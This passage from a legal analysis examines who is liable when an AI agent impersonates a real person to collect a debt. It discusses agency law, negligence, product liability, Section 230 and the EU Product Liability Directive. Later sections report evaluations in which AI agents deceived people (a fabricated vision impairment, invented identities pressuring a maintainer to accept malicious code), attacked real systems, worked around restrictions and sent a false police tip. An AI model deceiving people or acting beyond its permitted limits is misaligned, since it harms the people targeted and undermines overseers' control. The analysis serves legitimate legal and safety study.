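| 7.08 | The legal agent used apparent authority to commit or conceal the tort | Weak. The clerk relied on Ortiz's authority, not on Brook's |

Section 7.07 of the Restatement makes employers liable for torts their employees commit within the scope of employment. That scope excludes what an English judge in 1834 called a "frolic" of the employee's own. Under the Restatement, employees are within the scope when they do assigned work or anything else under the employer's control, but not during an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008) describes this as a simpler test that replaced numerous overlapping provisions in the previous edition.

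By that test, posing as Ortiz was not a frolic. Brook had assigned the agent to collect an invoice, the email was a way of collecting it, and the money went to Brook. It makes little difference that nobody asked for a forgery. Brook might be liable even if the AI agent's instructions banned impersonation. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. It still had to pay when a driver blocked a rival bus and caused a crash, because he was doing the company's work, though in a forbidden way.

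The AI agent's conduct might fall outside the scope if it had instead used Ortiz's name to sign up for computing services and used them for something unrelated to any debt. A court couldn't rely on testimony about the software's intent, but it could check the logs to see whether the sign-up furthered the task Brook had set. The case would be harder if the AI agent used the extra computing power to process Brook's invoices faster. That would loosely serve Brook's business, but a court might still find the connection too remote.

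California courts also consider whether the employee's conduct was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to treat the loss as a cost of the employer's business. Brook could argue that forgery by software is startling, but the UK AI Security Institute's account of fake identities weakens that argument.

On the tool view, a company can't use the frolic defence. DeMott rejects any comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic, because a tool has no employment to depart from. Brook would therefore be liable for the computing services as well as the email, if the claimant could prove every element of a tort. A company that persuades a court to treat its AI agent as an employee might thus gain a defence that the owner of a faulty machine doesn't have.

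### *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith* and *Morrison*

English courts apply two tests for vicarious liability. The wrongdoer must have been an employee of the defendant or in a similar relationship with it, and the wrong must be closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do. Under current law, software fails the first test because it is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. If a court extended the rule to AI agents, two leading cases on dishonest employees would be relevant to the second test.

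In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co.* (1912), a widow asked a firm of solicitors about selling two cottages. The firm's managing clerk persuaded her to sign documents that, without her knowing it, transferred the cottages to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although the clerk had acted entirely for his own benefit and the firm knew nothing about the fraud. The firm had put him in a position to deal with clients' property, and he committed the fraud while doing that kind of work.

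Ortiz could argue that Brook's case should be easier than *Lloyd*, because Brook's AI agent deceived the customer's clerk for Brook's benefit. But the widow in *Lloyd* trusted the firm's clerk because the firm had presented him as its representative, whereas the customer's clerk paid because he trusted Ortiz. English courts have treated it as important that the firm presented the person as its representative when the wrong is a lie, so *Lloyd* might not help the customer with a claim for deceit. It fits Ortiz's own claim no better, since she didn't rely on anything.

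In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee's data leak. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor with a grudge against the company, had the job of sending payroll data to its external auditors. He also published the data of almost 100,000 employees online and set up a false email account to frame a colleague. The court reasoned that publishing the data was not part of Skelton's job and that he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business.

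Unlike Skelton, Brook's AI agent had no vendetta, which helps the claimants under *Morrison*. But the Supreme Court also held that it was not enough that Skelton's job gave him the opportunity. Brook could argue that it had authorised emails in its own name, and that writing as the customer's finance director was a different activity. The claimants would say the agent was collecting a debt by dishonest means. I would expect the claimants' description to prevail if a court got that far, because the message's only purpose was to get the invoice paid.

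### Careless supervision

Ortiz and the customer could avoid these problems by arguing that Brook itself was careless. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or controlling a legal agent. The section doesn't strictly apply to software, but ordinary negligence law would produce much the same result, because people must also take reasonable care with their tools.

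The claimants would need to identify what Brook should have done, such as reading a sample of the AI agent's emails, requiring an employee to approve unusual payment requests, or switching the system off after a complaint. Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small action will start doing so reflexively, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse is therefore meant to ask only about more sensitive actions. A court might accept a similar policy from Brook, but would probably count a message about a disputed $40,000 as sensitive.

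Kolt's doubts about monitoring apply here because no employee can read thousands of emails an hour, so a court shouldn't expect Brook to catch every lie by reading them. A filter that blocks any sender name other than Brook's works at any speed and would have stopped this email. If Brook could have switched on such a filter and didn't, the claimants have a good case that Brook was careless. If only the software firm could have added one, the claimants should direct their complaint at the firm, and Brook's fault would be limited to choosing a product without one.

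Even when carelessness is clear, the economic loss rule may bar a negligence claim, since both claimants lost only money. This is a large disadvantage of negligence compared with vicarious liability for appropriation or fraud.

Under Section 7.06, a principal that must protect someone, by contract or by law, can't escape liability by delegating the job, "whether or not the delegate is an agent", so a court applying the rule needn't decide whether software can be a legal agent. A landlord with a legal duty to keep its stairs safe would still be liable if it left repair requests to an AI agent that ignored them. Brook had no comparable duty towards Ortiz.

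### What happens if Brook keeps the $40,000?

Brook's position gets worse once it learns what happened. Suppose the customer sends proof that Ortiz never wrote the email, and Brook finds the message in its AI agent's logs. If Brook returns the money promptly, it can reasonably argue that it never wanted the payment on those terms. If it keeps the money, it may ratify the impersonation.

Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards, so that the law treats it as authorised from the start. Knowingly accepting the benefits can be enough, as Frankfurt Kurnit notes. Brook couldn't keep the payment while disowning the email that produced it, because the Restatement requires a principal to ratify all of a transaction or none of it.

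Brook must know the important facts before it can ratify. The Restatement excuses a principal that didn't realise it was missing some of them, but that may not protect Brook if it knows it hasn't checked the logs and keeps the money anyway.

The customer may not need to rely on ratification, because it can probably get its $40,000 back through restitution. Brook's knowledge matters to a restitution claim mainly because money Brook spends after learning the truth doesn't count as innocently spent.

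Ratification matters more to Ortiz, because the $40,000 wasn't hers and restitution gives her nothing. If Brook has ratified the email, section 7.04 makes Brook liable as though it had authorised the impersonation, and Ortiz can claim her $10,000. Ratification could help her even if the customer had owed the debt. The customer would then have no right to a refund, but Brook would still have knowingly collected the money by using her name.

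Punitive damages may depend on ratification too. In California, an employer pays them for an employee's wrong only if an officer, director or managing agent ratified the conduct or was personally involved in certain other ways. If a court treated the AI agent like an employee, Brook could meet that condition if its finance chief decided to keep the money.

Brook could object that software can't be a legal agent, and that only an act by someone who acted, or claimed to act, as one can be ratified. A court that had already accepted the analogy with employees would probably reject this objection, and a court that treated the AI agent as a tool wouldn't need ratification to treat the email as Brook's. In England, Brook could also object that a principal can normally ratify only what someone claimed to do on its behalf, and the AI agent claimed to be Ortiz. Neither objection would let Brook keep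 the customer's money.

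## When is the model's developer liable?

The laboratory in the Ortiz example sold access to its model and never dealt with Dana Ortiz or the customer. But it had more influence than Brook or the software firm over what the model does when an honest reminder fails, and it probably has the most money.

Ortiz's best chances against the laboratory are negligence and product liability, which depends on whether what it sold was defective.

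### Did the laboratory owe Ortiz a duty of care?

A careless company is liable in negligence only if it owed the person it harmed a legal duty of care. Courts readily find such a duty when carelessness causes physical injury, but they hesitate when the harm is financial and the two sides have never dealt with each other.

US courts have disagreed about whether banks owe a duty to people whose identities impostors steal. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), impostors obtained credit cards in the plaintiff's name. South Carolina's Supreme Court held that the banks owed him no duty, because he wasn't their customer and any relationship was too remote. In *Patrick v. Union State Bank* (1996), Alabama's Supreme Court held that a bank did owe a duty to Patrick after it opened an account for a woman who used Patrick's stolen licence. The woman wrote bad cheques, and police jailed Patrick for them. Ortiz's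 position is closer to that of Huggins, who also had to clear his name. The laboratory is also more remote than either bank, because a bank can check the identity of the person opening the account.

Two recent AI cases are more encouraging for her. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app and Google, whose technology the app used, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the app's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, reasoning that by releasing the app the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they could control. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry and expects the defendants to contest this reasoning once there is evidence.

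In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over scam advertisements that its AI tools had allegedly helped to write. A company usually has no duty to protect strangers from other people's wrongs unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. The judge didn't require such a relationship, because the investors alleged that Meta had done "more than just sit idle" while fraudsters used its platforms. Ortiz could make the same argument against the laboratory, because its model composed the email.

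### What test reports and past incidents prove

A developer's own test reports can show what it should have foreseen. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. It didn't steal anyone's identity, but only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. A court could group the test with a later impersonation because in both cases an AI lied about who it was to finish a task.

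Incidents outside the laboratory's control can have the same effect once they are public. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI because experimental versions of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack a "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture, one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). California has yet to prove these claims, and the suit concerns a laboratory's own testing, not a model it sold to someone else.

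OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge identified by "every major AI lab". That reply could help a lab show that it was at least as careful as its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Matching competitors may not be enough to avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either.

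Suppose the laboratory's tests had found that its model posed as a real employee in 3 of 100 simulated debt collections. The laboratory could then no longer say that the Ortiz email was unforeseeable, whether or not it had published the result. It could say that it had warned the software firm, which should then have locked the sender's name, only if it had published.

In *Garcia*, too, Google employees had allegedly warned internally in 2021 that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The judge held that this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. Goldman points out that at such an early stage of the case, the judge couldn't consider evidence of what either company had done since to fix the problem. A developer in that position would want records of how it responded to the warnings, as well as records of its tests.

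A well-documented danger doesn't prove that the developer was careless. Ortiz would still have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take, such as training the model against impersonation, testing it on tasks with money at stake, or acting on deployers' complaints. A developer that had done all of this would have a good defence even if the model still occasionally impersonated someone.

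### Causation

Ortiz must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented this email. That is difficult because a model's behaviour varies from one run to the next. Suppose the model would impersonate someone in 10 out of a million debt-collection emails, and better training would have reduced this to 2. The training would have prevented 8 of the 10 impersonations, so there is an 80% chance it would have prevented the one that harmed Ortiz. Courts usually require more than 50%, so she would succeed. If the training would have reduced the number only to 6, the chance would be 40% and she would recover nothing.

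Mukherjee and Chang consider causation inquiries intractable for AI agents and would replace them with strict or no-fault schemes. Herbosch disagrees in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). He compares the difficulty to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with proper treatment, and argues that courts could extend the solutions they found there. One solution, accepted in some US states, is to compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. In the second version of Ortiz's case, this rule would give her 40% of her $10,000, or $4,000. But those states have mostly confined the rule to medicine, and it works only if someone can estimate the percentages. Ortiz would need the laboratory's test data, or an expert with enough access to rerun the tests.

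The laboratory could also argue that someone else's conduct broke the chain of causation. That argument fails if the risk of such conduct is what made the defendant's own actions negligent. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and caused a crash that killed another driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of its contest.

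OpenAI has used a version of this defence in three Florida lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*), and that it couldn't have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The laboratory in Ortiz's case has no criminal to blame, and California's AB 316 stops it from arguing instead that the AI agent caused the harm autonomously.

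The laboratory could still blame the software firm. A court might well put the whole loss on the firm if it had switched off a setting that stopped the model from writing under other people's names. But if the firm had only connected the model to email as the laboratory's manual recommended, the laboratory would have no unexpected conduct to blame.

### Is an AI model a product?

Under US product liability law, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, including injuries to people who didn't buy the product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of this law defines a product as tangible personal property and things sold and used in similar ways, such as electricity.

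Courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. An AI model is hard to classify under this distinction because it both produces text and operates tools.

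The judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction about the Character.AI app. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the app is a product if the alleged defect lies in its design, but not if the complaint is about "ideas or expressions" within it. The mother could therefore complain about missing age checks and reporting tools. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the decision as an extension of rulings on social media, where courts examined a platform's design instead of excluding software from product liability altogether. Goldman thinks the distinction makes no sense, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses.

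Under the judge's distinction, Ortiz has a better product claim against the software firm than against the laboratory. The firm built a system that could send email under any name, which is clearly a design choice. The laboratory supplied a model that tended to write lies when the truth didn't work. Ortiz would argue that this tendency is a design defect, and the laboratory would reply that the complaint is about the model's words.

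*Garcia* won't resolve this question, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, but other cases might. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated a group of lawsuits against OpenAI without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs in these twelve cases allege psychological harm to themselves or their relatives, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause a related suit over two deaths, but that ruling was about the suit's overlap with the state cases, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains. In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be a product.

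### Design defects and safer designs

If the model is a product, Ortiz has to show that it was defective. Many US courts apply a risk-utility test to designs, asking whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger without costing too much or making the product much less useful.

With ordinary software, an expert might point to a faulty instruction and write a better one. Herbosch contrasts a vending machine, which follows fixed rules, with an AI spam filter, which learns its rules from examples. An expert can't point to a line of code that made the model pose as Ortiz, so her alternative design would have to be a different way of training or restricting the model.

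Suppose the training that cuts impersonations from 10 to 2 per million emails also makes the model refuse 5,000 legitimate requests, such as an assistant's request to draft a letter for a manager to sign. Ortiz would say that preventing eight frauds justifies 5,000 refusals. The laboratory would reply that the software firm could have prevented all ten by locking the sender's name, with hardly any refusals. This is the laboratory's best argument on design, because a model that serves thousands of purposes can't easily tell whether a user has permission to write in someone else's name.

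The rules on proof differ between states. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That helps a plaintiff who can't see how a model was trained.

Herbosch suggests avoiding the risk-utility test by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle leaving the factory. A plaintiff who proves a manufacturing defect doesn't have to propose a safer design, and the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that it took care. However, a court can identify a cracked bottle by comparing it with the bottles the factory meant to make, and every copy of a model is the same. Courts would have to decide what counts as adequate data before they could find a model defective.

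### Warnings and component makers

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. The mother in *Garcia* said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge ruled that this was enough for her claim to continue.

Ortiz would never have seen a warning from the laboratory, so she would have to show that a warning to the software firm or Brook would have led one of them to act differently. The laboratory would answer that the firm was an expert buyer that already knew AI models could deceive people. A specific warning with instructions for locking the sender's name would give the laboratory a strong defence against an impersonation claim, unlike a general statement that the model "may make mistakes".

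The model's developer could also argue that it sold only a component. Under the 1998 restatement, the maker of a sound component usually isn't liable for a defect in the finished product unless it substantially participated in integrating the component and thereby caused the defect. In *Garcia*, the court accepted for the time being the allegation that Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson replied that the companies were entirely separate and that Google hadn't created, designed or managed the app.

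Goldman fears that this reasoning could make every company that licenses a model strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. The substantial participation requirement makes that less likely. A laboratory that sells the same online access to everyone hasn't taken part in designing a debt collector. If its engineers had spent a month helping the software firm tune the model to recover more money, Ortiz would have a much better case that the laboratory took part in the design.

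### Why financial loss is a problem

Even if the model were plainly defective, Ortiz probably couldn't recover compensation under product liability law. That law covers injuries to people, damage to their property, and financial losses that result from either, such as an injured person's lost wages. Ortiz's $10,000 loss and the customer's $40,000 loss didn't result from any physical injury or property damage. Harm to reputation usually falls under defamation law, which has its own rules on truth and fault that plaintiffs could avoid if product liability covered the same harm.

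Suppose a hospital's AI agent posed as a doctor and told a nurse to double a patient's dose. The patient could bring a product claim for the resulting injury if the court treated the software as a product. The impersonation would be much the same as in Ortiz's case, but the impersonated doctor would still have no product claim for the cost of clearing their name.

The economic loss rule creates a similar obstacle in negligence, even when the loss was foreseeable. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost when their customers left. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, although the losses were easy to foresee. The court allowed exceptions for special relationships, such as one created by a transaction meant to benefit the plaintiff, but the laboratory's sale to the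 software firm wasn't meant to benefit Ortiz.

### Section 230

The developer might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". This is why someone defamed in a Facebook post normally has to sue the author rather than Facebook.

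A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The laboratory's model, not anyone at Brook or the software firm, wrote the email in Ortiz's name. The laboratory would therefore struggle to argue that the words came entirely from someone else. It could point out that Brook supplied the invoice and perhaps Ortiz's name, but neither contained the false approval.

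On 24 March 2026, the same judge issued two rulings on whether Section 230 protects Meta from claims over scam advertisements. In *Bouck*, Meta's AI tool had allegedly generated some of the false text in the advertisements, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. He wrote that although the tool needed the scammers' ideas, the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that scammers had written, and the judge ruled that Section 230 barred their claims. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that anything new a model writes falls outside the immunity.

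*Bouck* isn't a firm precedent. The judge assumed the investors' allegations were true and made no findings of fact, as the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out. In June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the claims. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that the false statements were partly Meta's own, but that argument turned their case into the kind of securities suit that the law forbids.

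Ortiz could face a similar conflict, because she would argue that the email was the laboratory's own text to defeat Section 230, but that her complaint was about the model's design and not its text to bring a product claim under *Garcia*. She can probably argue both at the start of a case, and claims about design have sometimes avoided Section 230 anyway, according to Quinn Emanuel. Courts have become more reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least at an early stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). The immunity could be tested further by a suit from three Tennessee teenagers, who allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

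If a court did apply Section 230, Ortiz might invoke its exception for intellectual property law. Courts disagree about whether the exception covers publicity claims under state law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a Philadelphia newsreader sued over a dating advertisement on Facebook that used a security-camera picture of her. A federal appeals court held, by two votes to one, that her claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute was an intellectual property claim, so Facebook had no immunity from it. The federal appeals court that covers California had limited the exception to federal intellectual property law in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007).

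*Hepp* would probably not help Ortiz even in Pennsylvania. The statute there protects people whose names or likenesses have commercial value, such as television presenters. An appropriation claim by a finance director looks more like a privacy claim, and Section 230 has no exception for privacy claims.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU law treats software as a product, a question on which US judges are divided. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on defective products, number 2024/2853, covers AI systems that customers use over the internet and treats the developer as a manufacturer, who is liable without fault. Makers of defective components can also be liable, so the laboratory couldn't escape liability simply because the software firm had built the final system.

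However, the Directive excludes information from its definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already made this distinction under the older rules in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A laboratory could argue that a false email is also just information, but Ortiz would reply that the defect was in the software that sent it.

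She would still lose, because the Directive covers only certain losses.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or personal injury, including medically certified psychological harm | Yes | Ortiz develops an anxiety disorder that needs treatment |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the property is used only for work | A builder demolishes Ortiz's garage on the AI agent's forged instructions |
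| Loss of data | Yes, unless the data is used for work, even partly | An online service deletes Ortiz's family photographs after a forged request |
| Purely financial loss | No | The $10,000 Ortiz spent clearing her name |
| Invasion of privacy alone | No | The use of Ortiz's name |

The customer couldn't claim its $40,000 either, because the Directive doesn't cover this kind of financial loss and compensates only natural persons, not companies.

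The Directive therefore doesn't exclude impersonation itself, only the harms it usually causes. If Ortiz did develop a certified illness, she could claim for treatment and lost earnings, and the Directive would make her claim easier to prove. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She probably couldn't include the $10,000 in that claim, because she spent it on her reputation, not her health.

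The Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

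The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, would have been more useful to Ortiz. It wasn't limited to physical harm. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

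The withdrawal left these claims to each country's own law. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it and doesn't generally exclude financial losses, so Ortiz could recover there if she proved fault and causation. German negligence law protects a person's name and personality, though it generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. She might therefore do better in either country than under the Directive, but she wouldn't have the proposed help with evidence.

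### Open-weight models

Some laboratories publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The laboratory then can't see what the model writes, update the copies or cut off a deployer that misuses it. If the laboratory in the Ortiz example had released its model this way, Ortiz couldn't blame it for ignoring warning signs in the software firm's emails, because it would never have had access to those emails.

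But a laboratory that knows it can't correct a model later may need to take more care before releasing it. It should also expect some people to remove the model's safeguards through further training. Ortiz could argue that the release itself was careless. That argument would be strongest if the original model was already prone to impersonation, and weakest if the software firm had removed its safeguards. Section 230 would help the laboratory even less than before, because the laboratory published a file and didn't run the service that wrote the email.

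In the US, giving the model away doesn't automatically prevent a product liability claim, since a company can distribute a product commercially without charging for it. The EU exempts free and open-source software from product liability if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer then builds that software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software.

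A university that published a model for research would probably qualify for the exemption. A company that released one to attract paying customers might not, because the Directive also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. Not every open-weight model counts as open-source software, either. The Directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that users can freely run, change and redistribute, but some open-weight licences restrict who may use the model or what they may use it for.

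### The laboratory's position in the Ortiz case

In the US, Ortiz would probably lose against the laboratory on these facts, because it sold a general-purpose model, the software firm could have locked the sender's name, and her only loss was financial. The customer would face the same difficulties. If the laboratory paid anyone, it would more likely be the software firm or Brook, under an indemnity in their contracts.

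Ortiz would have a stronger case if the laboratory's engineers had helped build the debt collector, seen it pose as customers' employees in tests, and told nobody, because a warning might have prevented the email. She would still need a court to follow Alabama's approach to impersonated people instead of South Carolina's, and to extend it to someone who had lost money but had not been jailed.

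## Who is liable when it happens in a laboratory's own tests?

When a laboratory tests its own AI agent, it is the developer, the deployer and the user at once, because it has trained the model, given it tools and set its task. It therefore cannot blame the companies that build products with its model, as it can when it sells the model to them.

Suppose the laboratory in the Ortiz example tests how its model would collect debts by making up some invoices and telling the AI agent to get them paid. The emails are supposed to stay inside a simulation, but an engineer has left the test connected to the internet, and the AI agent writes to the real clerk in Dana Ortiz's name. Ortiz no longer has to work out which of three companies could have prevented the email, because the laboratory both made the model and ran the test. For the same reason, the laboratory can't say that it bought a reputable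 product or that a customer should have locked the sender's name.

Ortiz's claims that don't depend on carelessness are weaker here, though. Brook gained $40,000 from her name, but the laboratory gained only a test result, and a court might not count that as the advantage appropriation of identity requires. US product liability law covers companies that sell or distribute a product, so it doesn't normally apply to a model that has never left the laboratory. Fraud is also harder to prove than against Brook, because the staff who ran the test believed no real person would read the emails. Ortiz would mostly have to rely on negligence, and the economic loss rule could still defeat that claim.

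### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Outside evaluators run some tests, so the developer and the operator are again separate parties. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are a poor measure of how often models misbehave, because most of the actions were part of one agent's attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

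AISI had deliberately left the internet open to the AI agents and switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most the models could do. So the agents didn't escape from anything. The AI agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. It did this to complete the task, and nobody had told it to deceive people.

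The Record's article on AISI's technical report describes fabricated identities and endorsements from fake accounts that the AI agent controlled. The agent had also studied the public profiles of real developers, which may be why Cole wrote of fake profiles based on real people. But researching someone is different from posing as them, so probably nobody has a claim for appropriation like Ortiz's.

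The people the AI agent tried to deceive would struggle to show a loss, because a human reviewer refused the code and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. GitHub, where the agent opened its accounts, confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. It might sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show that AISI was bound by terms an AI agent had accepted, and its loss was probably little more than the cost of cleaning up.

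### Would AISI or Anthropic have to pay?

If someone had lost money, AISI would be the more obvious defendant, because it set the task, opened the internet connection and ran the monitoring. Its own account would help a claimant prove carelessness. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had not built real-time monitoring for this one. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the AI agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI also concedes it didn't reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

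The timing would also weaken AISI's position, because the first unsanctioned action in its tests came on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its AI agents had left a test and hacked another company. A claimant could argue that every evaluator should have checked its internet connections in those four days. AISI could reply that the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved attacks on computer systems, not lies to people, and that the known cases of AI deception had targeted automated graders.

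AISI could also argue that its work has public value. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an English court may consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity, and finding dangerous behaviour before a model's release is desirable. But AISI now plans tighter network controls that would keep its tests realistic, so it would struggle to argue that such controls would have made the work impossible.

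When the evaluator is a government body in England, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for torts that its servants or legal agents commit. Software can't commit a tort, so a claimant would need to show that a human official was careless.

An American claimant would do worse in a US court, where foreign governments are immune from most lawsuits. An exception covers some torts that cause injury or property loss in the US, but it excludes misrepresentation and deceit. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man living in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed his claim because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. The US government has a similar immunity from claims of deceit, so a US government evaluator would be no easier to sue for fraud.

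Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and allowed AISI, a trusted evaluator, to run it without classifiers. Anthropic could argue that AISI was an expert, had asked for those conditions and controlled the network. That is a good defence unless Anthropic had seen the model invent people in its own tests and hadn't told AISI. In a later study of its own incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A developer that has such a result and lends the model to another evaluator without disclosing it would share the blame for what followed. An English court could then hold both the developer and the evaluator liable for the same loss.

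### Anthropic's disclosures

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an evaluation connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one partner had built all the evaluations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In the resulting incidents, one model uploaded a malicious software package, another attacked outside systems, and a third attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

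A company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. US courts make an exception for work that is dangerous unless somebody takes special precautions, and a hacking test on a model without its usual safeguards might qualify. The exception grew out of cases about physical injuries, so a court might not extend it to financial losses. A claimant would have an easier case arguing that Anthropic itself was careless, if its staff could have checked the connection and didn't. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness.

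On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one case that comes close to impersonation, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip gave no name, so the model hadn't taken anyone's identity, and the police marked it as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

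If the model had signed the tip as a real neighbour of a victim, detectives might have questioned that neighbour, who would have had to wait two months for an explanation. The neighbour's situation would be more like that of Patrick, whom Alabama police jailed over an impostor's cheques, than that of someone who only had to write a few letters. The city probably could not recover the cost of following up the tip. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to make a railway pay for a city's emergency services after a derailment, because the public normally bears such costs.

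### The break-in at Hugging Face

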